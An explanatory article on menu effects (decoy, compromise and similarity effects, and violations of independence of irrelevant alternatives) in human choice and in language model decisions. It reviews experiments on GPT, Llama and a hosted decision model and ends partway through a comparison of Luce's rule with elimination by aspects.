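# Menu effects in language model decisions and the design of agent action sets

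## What is a menu effect?

A menu effect is a change in choice that comes from the composition or layout of a menu rather than from any change in the options compared. A menu here is the set of options that a chooser sees at one decision, including their order and labels. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have documented menu effects in people for half a century. The concept now also applies to language models, which pick products, suppliers and software tools for their users from lists that someone else has written.

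Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software, has to choose between two transcription services for a recorded interview. Service A gets 95% of the words right and costs $30. Service B gets 88% right and costs $12. The agent picks A. Now suppose it can also choose service C, which gets 80% right and costs $12, so nobody should prefer it to B. The agent does not pick C, but it switches from A to B, even though nothing about A, B or the interview has changed.

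Service A is more accurate than B but costs more, so choosing between them means trading accuracy against price. C costs the same as B but is less accurate. This makes C a dominated option, meaning that it is worse than another option on at least one attribute and better on none. B dominates C, but A does not, because A costs more than C. Researchers call B the target, A the competitor and C the decoy.

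### Luce's rule, and two ways to break it

Saying that the menu changed a choice requires some account of how choice would go if the menu did not matter. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied the usual one in 1959. Each option i has a fixed positive strength v_i, and the probability of choosing it from a menu S is its share of the total strength on that menu:

P(i|S) = v_i / Σ v_j, where the sum runs over every option j in S.

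The multinomial logit, the most common choice model in economics, has the same form. In this model, the strength of an option is the exponential of a weighted sum of its attributes (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*).

Divide P(i|S) by P(j|S) and the sum cancels, leaving v_i / v_j. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on which other options are available. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. (The name is a little treacherous: Rieskamp and colleagues give it to a weaker condition, about the ordering of choice probabilities rather than their ratios.)

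IIA is implausible when a new option closely resembles an old one. In the standard example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, so car and bus have equal strength. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter does not care about colour, so the blue bus has the same strength as the red one. Luce's rule now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the probability of driving falls from a half to a third. More plausibly, the commuter would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of car to red bus would then go from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) notes that economists had known about failures of this kind since Gérard Debreu described them in 1960.

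Regularity is a much weaker condition than IIA. It requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Luce's rule satisfies it because a new option only adds to the denominator. More generally, regularity holds whenever the odds among the old options stay constant, because if the new option is chosen with probability q, the probability of each old option is multiplied by 1 − q. Any violation of regularity therefore also violates IIA, but the reverse is not true. The believable commuter violates only IIA, because neither the car nor the red bus becomes more likely to be chosen.

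A decoy can break regularity as well as IIA. Suppose a chooser splits 50/50 between target and competitor, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 60% for the target, 38% for the competitor and 2% for the decoy. The odds of choosing the target over the competitor rise from 1:1 to about 1.6:1, which breaks IIA, and the target's share rises by ten points, which breaks regularity. If the shares had instead become 48%, 40% and 12%, the odds would still have shifted towards the target, but regularity would have held because the decoy took enough to keep the target below 50%. Huber and colleagues suspected that regularity had held in earlier experiments for a similar reason, since the added options were good enough to win a substantial share. In 1977 Luce still described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

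A breach of either condition is not automatically an error, since a menu can carry information about the options on it.

### The effects in people

In the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, adding a decoy raises the target's share of choices, as in the transcription example. Huber and colleagues established the effect with 153 business students who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time. The size of the increase depended on the decoy's position on the grid. In the beer version, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The last column averages over all six products.

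| Decoy | Price (dollars) | Quality | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price as the target, lower quality | 1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Same price, much lower quality | 1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Higher price, lower quality | 2.20 | 40 | 8 points |
| Higher price, same quality | 2.20 | 50 | 4 points |

The most effective decoys were worse than the target on the target's weak attribute, as service C is. Making such a decoy even worse did not increase the effect. The 4-point gain in the last row was not statistically significant.

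In the compromise effect, an option is chosen more often when the other options make it the middle one. None of the options has to be dominated. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among products such as calculators, where models with more functions had a higher risk of breakdown. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk received 26% of choices when it was the simplest of three, and 48% when a simpler one in the set made it the middle option. Across five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share of choices by about 17.5 percentage points.

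The 16-function calculator faced different rivals in the two cases, so one might object to the comparison. Simonson avoided this problem in a test with calculator batteries by showing students an extreme option they could not choose, so the same two batteries were available every time. One of them took 66% of choices when the unavailable battery made it the middle option and 40% when it did not. Its odds of being chosen over the other fell from about 2:1 to 2:3, which clearly violates IIA.

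In the similarity effect, a new option takes share mainly from the options it resembles, as the blue bus does. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated it in 1972 with very small groups. According to the summary in *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013), all eight subjects showed the effect when choosing between gambles, six of eight when choosing between candidates, and only three of eight with simple perceptual stimuli. In Trueblood's own experiment, 62 students picked the largest of several rectangles, and 69% of them showed the effect. The similarity effect works against the other two. A decoy usually resembles its target, so if similarity were all that mattered, the decoy would take share from the target.

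A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser actively picks another. Changing the default changes the status of one option without adding or removing any. Organ donation is the classic case. In an online experiment with 161 people, published in 2003, 42% agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, against 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. Switching took one mouse click. With no default, 79% agreed, so in this case it was the opt-in rule that moved people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. Defaults are the best-known kind of nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any options or changing payoffs much.

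### How robust is the attraction effect?

The attraction effect had become a textbook finding, but *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) did not find it in any of 19 experiments in which people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute instead of reading a number for it. In one experiment, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a watered-down grape drink cut the share of normal grape from 53% to 39%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Frederick and colleagues called this reverse pattern a repulsion effect.

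Frederick and colleagues' most informative experiments varied only how the chances were shown. People chose between a safe gamble (a 73% chance of 197 dollars) and a risky one (a 28% chance of 516 dollars), with or without a decoy that the risky gamble dominated. When people saw the chances as numbers, the decoy doubled the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they saw the same chances on a shaded wheel, the decoy raised it only from 24% to 26%. Frederick and colleagues also tried and failed to replicate five earlier reports of attraction with less abstract materials, including Trueblood's rectangles.

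Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, came to a similar view after 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. They got 11 reliable results, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both reduced the effect.

The three researchers who had discovered the effect replied the same year, arguing that attraction has preconditions. The chooser must not already strongly prefer one of the two main options, must be able to notice the dominance, and must not have strong feelings about the decoy itself. It also matters how much people differ in the weight they give each attribute. An experiment that misses one of these conditions will give patchy results. This is a reasonable defence of the effect's existence, but it leaves the effect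 with much less practical reach, because many shoppers do have a prior preference.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not quite ended it. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) showed that the attraction effect can occur with pictures. Participants chose between a big, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Adding a big bottle that was only partly full raised the share of the full big bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%. But when the attributes had no natural scale, such as colour, the decoy made people less likely to choose its target. The effect seems to depend on whether people can perceive the attribute as a quantity.

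These findings affect what we should expect of language models, which mostly receive their options as text. The human effect is strongest when options are presented as numbers, such as prices, ratings and response times. A list of software tools described in sentences looks more like the verbal materials that gave Yang and Lynn weak results. So there is no single human benchmark for models, and a comparison means little unless the people and the model were given the options in the same form.

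### How a language model chooses

A person or program writes a language model's options into its prompt, the text that the model receives as input. In a simple test, the options may be three lines labelled A, B and C, and the model answers with a letter. An agent's menu is its action set, the tools and actions it can call at a given step. The model learns about each tool from the tool description, which consists of a name, some explanatory text and a list of parameters. The model chooses by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, and the surrounding software carries out the call. Some action sets include an escalation channel, an action that lets the agent report a problem to someone else instead of proceeding.

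Underneath, the model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each possible next token it computes a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The formula is Luce's rule, with exp(z_i / T) as the strength of option i, but language models need not obey IIA. Luce's rule assumes fixed strengths, whereas a model computes its scores from the whole prompt, including the lines that describe the other options. Adding service C to the list may therefore change the scores for A and B, and measurements are needed to determine whether it does and by how much.

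Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may nearly determine the choice before the model reaches the letter or tool name, so the probability of that final token reveals little. Researchers instead estimate the share of complete runs that end in each option by running the same prompt many times and counting the results.

### Noise and position

The transcription agent changed its pick from A to B when C appeared. On its own, that observation proves almost nothing.

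Sampling noise can look like a menu effect. If an agent picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 whatever else is on the list, it will often pick A on one run and B on the next. People are inconsistent too. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people typically reverse about a quarter of their choices when offered the same pair of roughly equal gambles twice. In the 1982 decoy experiment, 93 of the students chose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. In about a fifth of the cases where they had not picked the decoy, they switched between target and competitor. In 69 of those cases the student had chosen the target only when the decoy was present, as the attraction effect predicts, and in the other 40 only when it was absent. Counting all 109 switches as menu effects would overstate the effect several times over, because the evidence for it is the imbalance between the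 two directions.

Repeat tests are easier with models in one respect, because a model that starts each run from a fresh prompt can't remember its earlier choices. Huber and colleagues thought their repeat test came out weak because students remembered what they had chosen. But if the target's true share is 50% without the decoy and 60% with it, an experimenter still needs nearly 400 runs of each menu for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always produces its highest-scoring token, removes most of the noise, but it also makes a shift from 51% to 49% look like a complete reversal and hides a shift from 90% to 60%.

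The other problem is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. A model that ignores the content and always picks the second item will choose A from the list B, A. If an experimenter adds C at the top, making the list C, B, A, the model will choose B. This result looks the same as the opening example, but dominance did not cause it. Position bias is also a menu effect, but it comes from the menu's layout and needs a different remedy from an effect of composition. Because adding an option necessarily moves some of the others, experimenters usually shuffle the list. Three options have six possible orders, and a composition effect should remain after averaging over all of them.

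Layout also affects people's choices. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* (Trueblood, Liu and colleagues) reviews experiments in which rearranging the options on a screen cancelled or reversed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The olive oil result, however, held whether the decoy was in the middle or at the side.

A second precaution controls for preference. A model may choose accurate services more often whatever else is on the menu, and if the accurate service is always the target, that preference will look like an effect of the decoy. Trueblood and colleagues therefore use two menus, one with a decoy for each main option, and calculate the target's relative share, which is its total share across both menus divided by the combined share of target and competitor. A value of 0.5 means no effect. In Simonson's replication of the attraction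 effect, for example, the cheaper of two beers won 43% of choices as the target and 19% as the competitor, while the better, more expensive one won 77% and 55%. The relative share is (43 + 77) / (43 + 77 + 19 + 55), or about 0.62, with the students' general preference for the better beer removed. Because both menus contain three options, this measure cannot show whether regularity failed. An experimenter must also run the two-option menu, in both orders, to test that.

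## Do language models respond to decoys and middle options as people do?

Some language models respond to decoys and middle options as people do, on some menus. In different experiments, adding a decoy moved GPT-4 strongly towards the target, hardly moved GPT-4o and pushed GPT-4o-mini away from the target. Researchers have tested middle options much less. Most of the models in these experiments came out before 2025, so the results don't describe the models people use now.

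### Shopping with a decoy

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted the 1982 decoy experiment for language models. Each prompt asked a model to choose between brands of frying pan, phone, car or property, given a price and a quality rating for each option. Control prompts offered two options. Treatment prompts added a decoy that differed from its target by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality, or in both. Using several wordings and every order of the options, they produced 432 control and 5,184 treatment prompts. They calculated the score as the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, so a positive score means the choices violated regularity.

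The experiment compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further on instructions and good responses to them. Some of the tuned models had also been trained using human ratings of their answers. The scores below are in percentage points.

| Model | Type | Expensive option as target | Cheaper option as target |
|---|---|---|---|
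| GPT-3 (davinci) | base | −15 | −17 |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | −13 | −8 |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned, with human ratings | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | base | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | tuned | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | base | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | tuned | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | tuned, with human ratings | +38 | +5 |

GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so its prompts included one unrelated example of a choice, such as a white shirt or a black one.

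Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies the decoy effect. The table supports this only in part. GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, regardless of its content. Averaged over all orders, a model that always picks the last option chooses the target from half of the two-option menus and a third of the three-option menus, which gives a score of −17. GPT-3's scores are very close to that. The rise from −17 to −8 in text-davinci-002 may therefore mean only that the tuned model's answers depended more on the content of the options, which would be an improvement rather than a sign of susceptibility to decoys.

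All four clearly positive scores (+8, +20, +24 and +38) came from tuned models, but none of those models showed a clear effect for both targets. GPT-4 came closest, though its +5 for the cheaper option was not statistically significant.

Flan-T5's score of −18 has a different explanation. Without a decoy, it chose the expensive option nearly 100% of the time, so a decoy could hardly raise that share. When the decoy cost even more, Flan-T5 sometimes chose it, paying more for a product that was no better. People almost never do this in decoy experiments. A negative score can come from position bias or a crude preference for high prices, and neither is closely related to the human repulsion effect.

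### Hiring a nurse

Some of the most detailed evidence of attraction comes from a simulated hiring task. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) told GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-instruct) and GPT-4 (a GPT-4 Turbo preview) to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and pick one candidate. The six jobs were full-stack developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist, house cleaner and nurse. Each required two qualifications, which the instructions described as equally important.

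For the nurse position, the target had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, the competitor had 6 and 3, and the decoy had 2 and 5. The decoy had one year less than the target in both areas but two years more than the competitor in patient care. Hiring databases can produce such decoys by accident, for instance by keeping someone's old CV alongside the current one.

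The engineer and psychologist jobs required a degree and experience. For both, the target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy a master's degree and 2 years.

Valkanova and Yordanov tested all six orders of the candidates. They could read the probability of each answer directly from GPT-3.5, while for GPT-4 they drew 100 answers per order at a temperature of 1, or 600 per menu. Adding the decoy raised the target's share in all six jobs with GPT-3.5, and raised it significantly with GPT-4 in every job except mechanical engineer. The average shift was larger with GPT-4.

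With 600 answers per menu, a shift from an even split has to reach about 7 percentage points to be significant at the study's 1% level, so the shifts in those five jobs were roughly that large or larger. The shift could be much larger for a single ordering of the candidates. GPT-4 almost always chose the target when the nurse candidates appeared in the order decoy, competitor, target, but almost never chose it without the decoy.

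That example shows a weakness in the statistics. GPT-4 often gave nearly the same answer every time it saw a given order, so its 600 answers are closer to six independent observations. If its answer flips completely in one order, the average moves by 17 points. The significance tests therefore overstate the strength of the GPT-4 results, and the repetition across jobs is better evidence.

### Moving the third candidate around

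Valkanova and Yordanov then mapped the effect for each job by giving the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications. The broad pattern was the same as in people. When only the target or only the competitor dominated the third candidate, the dominating candidate's share rose. When both dominated the third candidate, adding it made little difference.

Which decoys worked best depended on how the qualifications were measured. In the two jobs that used degrees as a qualification, the strongest decoys had the same degree as the target but less experience, the target's weak attribute. Huber and colleagues found that decoys of this kind also worked best on people. Giving the decoy a PhD also produced a significant effect when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer, where the first experiment had found none. In the jobs that measured both qualifications in years, the strongest decoys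 were worse than the target on both attributes, although decoys of that kind had a weaker effect on people.

GPT-3.5 responded to decoys in a fairly small region of the map. GPT-4, the newer and more capable model, was less predictable here. It responded to a wider range of third candidates, and the size of its response varied more.

Some of the third candidates were phantom decoys, which are options that are better than the target but unavailable to the chooser. These candidates lacked the valid work permit that the job required. Earlier experiments found that people who see a phantom decoy choose the target more often, even though the phantom makes the target look worse by comparison. Both models showed signs of the same effect, though less consistently than with ordinary decoys.

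A further test changed only the pronouns. The target and competitor had opposite genders, and the decoy was described as either male or female. With GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's share only when the two had the same gender. For two jobs, a male decoy reduced the female target's share. Gender doesn't affect whether one candidate dominates another, so the result suggests that the effect depends on how closely the decoy resembles the target as well as on dominance. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average. It made no difference for three of the six jobs, but for the other three, the decoy worked best when its gender matched both the target's gender and the job's stereotypical gender.

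### Candidates in the middle

The same maps contain some evidence of a compromise effect. When the third candidate had 1 year of the first qualification and 8 of the second, the target (3 and 6) became the middle option between that candidate and the competitor (6 and 3). GPT-4 then chose the target more often, while GPT-3.5 showed this shift much less.

Valkanova and Yordanov also found that the target lost a lot of share when the third candidate was the most balanced, and they took this as another sign of compromise. This is weaker evidence, because a balanced candidate whom nobody dominates is a serious rival, and Luce's rule also predicts that such a rival takes share from the target. Separating the two explanations would require looking at the odds between target and competitor, as Simonson did with batteries.

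### A warning that did not help

Valkanova and Yordanov added a long warning to the prompt. It explained both kinds of decoy, gave a worked example about hiring an interpreter, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any candidate whom another dominated. On average, the warning did not significantly change the decoy effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist and slightly increased it in other jobs. Rewording the recruiter's role in four ways, some with explicit demands for impartiality, did not reliably change the effect either.

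Six jobs is a small sample for detecting a modest improvement. More importantly, the warning recommended taking time and comparing candidates two by two, but the prompt required a single-letter answer, so the model could not write out any comparison. The failure is therefore weak evidence about models that reason in text before answering, which Valkanova and Yordanov did not test.

### What the controls rule out

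Shuffling the order rules out position bias as the whole explanation. As with GPT-3 in the shopping task, a model that follows only position or letters will, on average across all orders, choose the target less often from three candidates than from two, so it cannot produce a positive shift.

A mixture of position bias and preference can also raise the target's share without a decoy effect. Suppose a model mildly favours the target but always picks the first of two candidates, so the target gets 50% of the choices across both orders. If position matters less on a longer menu, the mild preference has more influence and the target's share rises, whoever the third candidate is. Averaging over orders does not remove this problem. The decoy maps are better evidence of a decoy effect, because the benefit moved to the competitor when the competitor dominated the third candidate, whereas a longer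 menu alone would have kept favouring the target.

The mirrored values also give both nurses nine years of experience in total, so neither is better if the two qualifications count equally. But the model may not weight them equally, whatever its instructions. In a few cases the target's share was well away from 50% even without a decoy, and Valkanova and Yordanov note that they did not control for the order in which each candidate's qualifications appeared. Comparing the two menus mostly cancels out a stable preference of this kind, unless the preference is so strong that the share has no room to change, as happened with Flan-T5.

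Neither control addresses the models' familiarity with decoy experiments. The standard experiment offers two options that trade off against each other and a third that only one of them dominates, and the training data of large models probably includes many descriptions of this layout. Some of the shift could come from models reproducing the published result.

### Other models, other signs

He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, tested four models from 2024 on choices among phones, job candidates, holidays, business ventures and careers. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 4 points in GPT-4o, 13 in Llama 3 70B and 10 in Llama 3 8B, but lowered it by 39 in GPT-4o-mini. The increases are in the same range as the 9-point average that Huber and colleagues found in students.

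Some of GPT-4o-mini's drop (−39) could reflect ordinary competition from the third phone, or even a response to the printed template, which labels that phone as the decoy. In the phone version, the first two phones cost the same, either $800 or $900, and the decoy cost $850, $1,000 or $600. At $600, the decoy had a weaker battery than the target but was much cheaper, so the target did not dominate it. A model may have picked it for its low price.

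The experiment mainly tested how assigning the model a personality in the prompt affects its decoy score. A conscientious personality raised GPT-4o's score from 4 to 23 points, and a neurotic one lowered Llama 3 70B's from +13 to −15. Since a sentence or two about character can reverse the sign, a decoy score describes a model together with its prompt, and it is risky to quote it as a fixed property of the model.

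*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* reports a more uniform result. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects and found all four. Attraction and repulsion are opposites, so finding both means the direction depended on the menu. As in the hiring task, the maps of where each effect occurs differed somewhat from those of people, so the models matched people in the kinds of effect they showed but not in their size.

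Xie and colleagues also asked the models for suggestions and lists of pros and cons, since most users want advice rather than a decision. The other options on the menu influenced those answers too, so the effects are less likely to come only from forcing the model to name one option.

### Digital twins

All these experiments compare models with people in general. A stricter comparison gives the same menus to particular people and to their digital twins, which are language models prompted with a large amount of information about one person so that they imitate that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and circumstances.

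In one of their 19 studies, 501 people and their 501 twins each made three hypothetical purchases. One menu had two options, one added a decoy, and one added an option meant to make the target the middle choice. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described in text by price and quality. The researchers wrote the descriptions for the study, so the twins could not have seen them in training, though the layout was familiar.

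The people showed a significant attraction effect, but the twins did not. The twins chose the target slightly less often with the decoy present, though the difference was not significant. Overall, they also chose the target far more often than the people did, which left less room for a decoy to increase that share.

Neither group showed a compromise effect on average. Adding the third option did not significantly change how often people chose the target, but it significantly reduced how often the twins chose it. Peng and colleagues describe the twins' result as a negative effect, but it is not clear that the compromise effect reversed, because they compared the target's share among three options with its share among two. A third option normally takes some share from the others if neither of them dominates it. Simonson's test was more lenient because it compared an option's share when it was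 in the middle of three with its share when it was at one end.

The people who took longer over their choices did show a compromise effect. This fits the argument of Trueblood and colleagues that attention helps determine whether context effects appear, vanish or reverse. The twins of the slower people did not show this effect.

The twins also did poorly at predicting the choices of the people they were modeled on. Twin and person made the same choice in 58% of cases with two options, 59% with the decoy menu and 55% with the compromise menu. Peng and colleagues compare the two three-option results with the 33% that random guessing would achieve. That baseline is too low for the decoy menu, because people rarely pick the dominated option and guessing between the other two would be right nearly half the time. Across all 19 studies, the average correlation between a person's answers and the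 twin's was only about 0.2.

These results are consistent with the finding that GPT models have context effects of their own, because answering directly is a different task from imitating a named shopper. The results do count against using twins to predict how a new product will change what customers buy, because that requires accurately reproducing the human menu effect.

### What about newer models?

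Direct tests have not kept up with model releases. Goel (2026), in *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, included a decoy test, but the model was again GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) is a pre-registered test of the broader question of whether the choices of Jev, a hosted decision model, depend on the set of options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added compromise options to moral dilemmas for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but adding a new compromise is different from making an existing option the middle one.

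There is better evidence that models from 2026 remain sensitive to other kinds of context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The menu always had two options, which appeared in both orders. They varied a line about the shopper, who might, for example, be buying a well-earned treat or making an ordinary practical purchase.

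Every model chose the premium version more often when the line suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive, and written reasoning sometimes increased the effect. This is not a decoy effect, and it may not be a mistake, since someone buying a treat probably cares more about quality.

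The models matched people less well in how they weighed price and quality than in what they chose. Sun and colleagues were testing a theory that people in the mood to buy a treat pay less attention to price and more to quality. In the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both changes. So even when a 2026 model's choices shift in the same direction as people's, it may not react to a new price, or to a dominated third product, as a person would.

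## Do the odds between two options stay fixed when others are added?

In nearly every model that researchers have tested, adding an option shifts the odds between two others. The exceptions are models that score each option without the rest of the menu in their input.

A decoy experiment needs a special kind of third option. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) allows a more general test because it covers any added option, whether good, bad, similar to one of the others or unrelated to them. The test also detects shifts too small to change which option is chosen most often.

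*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the problem by asking language models the survey question "How important is family in your life?" When "not at all important" is one of the options, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". When that option is removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though it had received almost no probability. The odds between "very important" and "not very important" would then have fallen from 12:1 to 5:1.

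### Measuring a shift in the odds

Researchers usually measure such changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

L = ln(P(A) / P(B))

L is measured in nats. It is zero when A and B are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. A shift of x nats multiplies the odds by e^x, so the survey example is a shift of about 0.9 nats. The resulting change in a probability depends on its starting value. The table assumes that A and B are the only options with much probability.

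| Shift towards A | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes | 70% becomes | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 1.22 | 55% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.5 nats | 1.65 | 62% | 79% | 97% |
| 1 nat | 2.72 | 73% | 86% | 98% |

In a choice between two options, a 1-nat shift in log-odds against one of them lowers its probability from 70% to 46%. A decoy that changes a 50/50 split to 60% for the target and 38% for the competitor shifts their log-odds by 0.46 nats toward the target.

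### Testing a hosted decision model

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) is based on 299,463 calls to one model, jev-1.13.0, at a total cost of $6.79. Jev is a "System One" model, which *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model that returns a probability for each possible answer and generates no text. A program sends Jev a text, a question and a list of options, and can then act on the probabilities directly. TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, according to *Jev CEO* (AI Engineer, 2026).

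The task was to label 2,500 texts, which included messages to a bank (77 possible intents), requests to a virtual assistant (150 intents) and news stories (four topics). For each text, A was the right label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. Rajput and colleagues measured shifts on the 647 texts where A and B had each received at least 5% probability, since the choice between A and B was hardly in doubt for the rest. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest hundredth and often returns exact zeros, so the researchers added 0.005 to each probability before taking logarithms.

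They compared a menu of just A and B with menus that had one more option. Suppose a customer asks why a new card has not come, A is "card arrival" and B is "card delivery estimate". The third option was one of five kinds:

- a label from an unrelated field, such as "sports"
- a random label from the same set
- the label most similar to A
- the label most similar to B
- a paraphrase of B, such as "expected card delivery date"

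Before the first measurement, Rajput and colleagues registered five hypotheses with a rule for judging each, and froze the texts, the added options and the analysis code. This left little room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They ran the three-option menus in all six orders and averaged every comparison over both orders of A and B.

Jev can return different probabilities for identical calls, and this creates a problem. Noise pushes the measured log-odds up or down, so the absolute difference between two menus will be above zero even if the added option does nothing. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every menu twice and calculated

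y = (measured shift)² − ½(n₃² + n₂²)

where n₃ is the difference between the two runs of the three-option menu and n₂ is the same for the two-option menu. If one measurement has noise variance v, a comparison of two measurements has noise variance 2v. That is true of the measured shift, and it is also true of n₃ and n₂. Half the sum of their squares therefore averages 2v, which is exactly what noise adds to the squared shift, and subtracting it leaves the square of the true shift. On simulated data with no real shift, y averaged zero, while simply subtracting the absolute noise from the absolute shift gave answers that were too high.

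### What one extra option does

The table gives the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which is the square root of the average squared shift and ignores direction. The next column gives the average shift, including its direction, when the added option came last. The final column covers all the bank messages, including undisputed ones.

| Added option | RMS shift, bank (nats) | RMS shift, assistant (nats) | Average shift towards the right answer (nats) | Top choice changed, bank |
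|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated field | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to right answer | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of wrong answer | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

All ten RMS shifts were statistically significant. The smallest were only slightly larger than the run-to-run noise in the same comparisons (0.15 to 0.17 nats), and the largest were about three times the noise. Even a label from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds between the other two. It raised the odds of the right answer on some texts and lowered them on others, so its average shift was close to zero and average shares alone would show almost no effect.

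Few of these shifts changed Jev's top choice. Repeating an identical call changed it about 1% of the time, while adding an option changed it in 5% to 6% of bank messages and 14% to 16% of disputed messages. Adding the paraphrase of B changed more choices, but some of those changes were probably from B to the paraphrase, which scored higher than the original wording in a quarter of the disputed texts.

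An option similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer, which is the similarity effect. An option similar to the right answer did not detectably hurt the right answer. Both moved the odds further towards the right answer when they came first on the list, by 0.18 and 0.10 nats respectively. Rajput and colleagues conclude that the results rule out attraction, which would have helped the wrong answer when a similar option joined it. Their conclusion holds for these menus but does not contradict the decoy effects in hiring and shopping, because the study included no dominated options. One intent label can resemble another without being dominated by it.

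Giving the options names like "Option 37" and moving the label text into a description did not reduce the shifts, so the effect does not come only from the wording of the names.

### Adding a paraphrase

The paraphrase is the most informative of the five because two theories of choice make exact and opposite predictions about it. Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase acts like the blue bus and takes probability from the right answer too.

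The rival theory is elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972. The chooser picks a feature, or aspect, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. In the example in *Elimination by aspects*, a traveller first drops all hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach. More important aspects are more likely to come up first. An aspect that every remaining option has eliminates none of them, so the choice depends on aspects that only some of them have. According to Indiana University's *Heuristic Choice Models*, when there are two options, each one's chance of being chosen is proportional to the total value of the aspects that only it has.

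Suppose A's own aspects have total value a, and B and a perfect paraphrase of it share aspects with total value b. A wins if the first aspect drawn is its own, which happens with probability a / (a + b). Otherwise A is eliminated, and B and its paraphrase split the remaining probability. A's chance is therefore the same as before the paraphrase was added. If no options share any aspects, the first draw determines the choice, and the probabilities follow Luce's rule. This fits Kohli and Jedidi's (2015) finding that the multinomial logit is a special case of elimination by aspects.

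Rajput and colleagues tested this by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer to the menu. They used 547 disputed bank and assistant texts, leaving out those where the paraphrase was closer in meaning to the right answer than to the wrong one. With two options, the right answer received 0.656 on average and the wrong one 0.344. Luce's rule gives the paraphrase the same strength as the wrong answer, so adding it should lower the right answer to 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344), or about 0.49.

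| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
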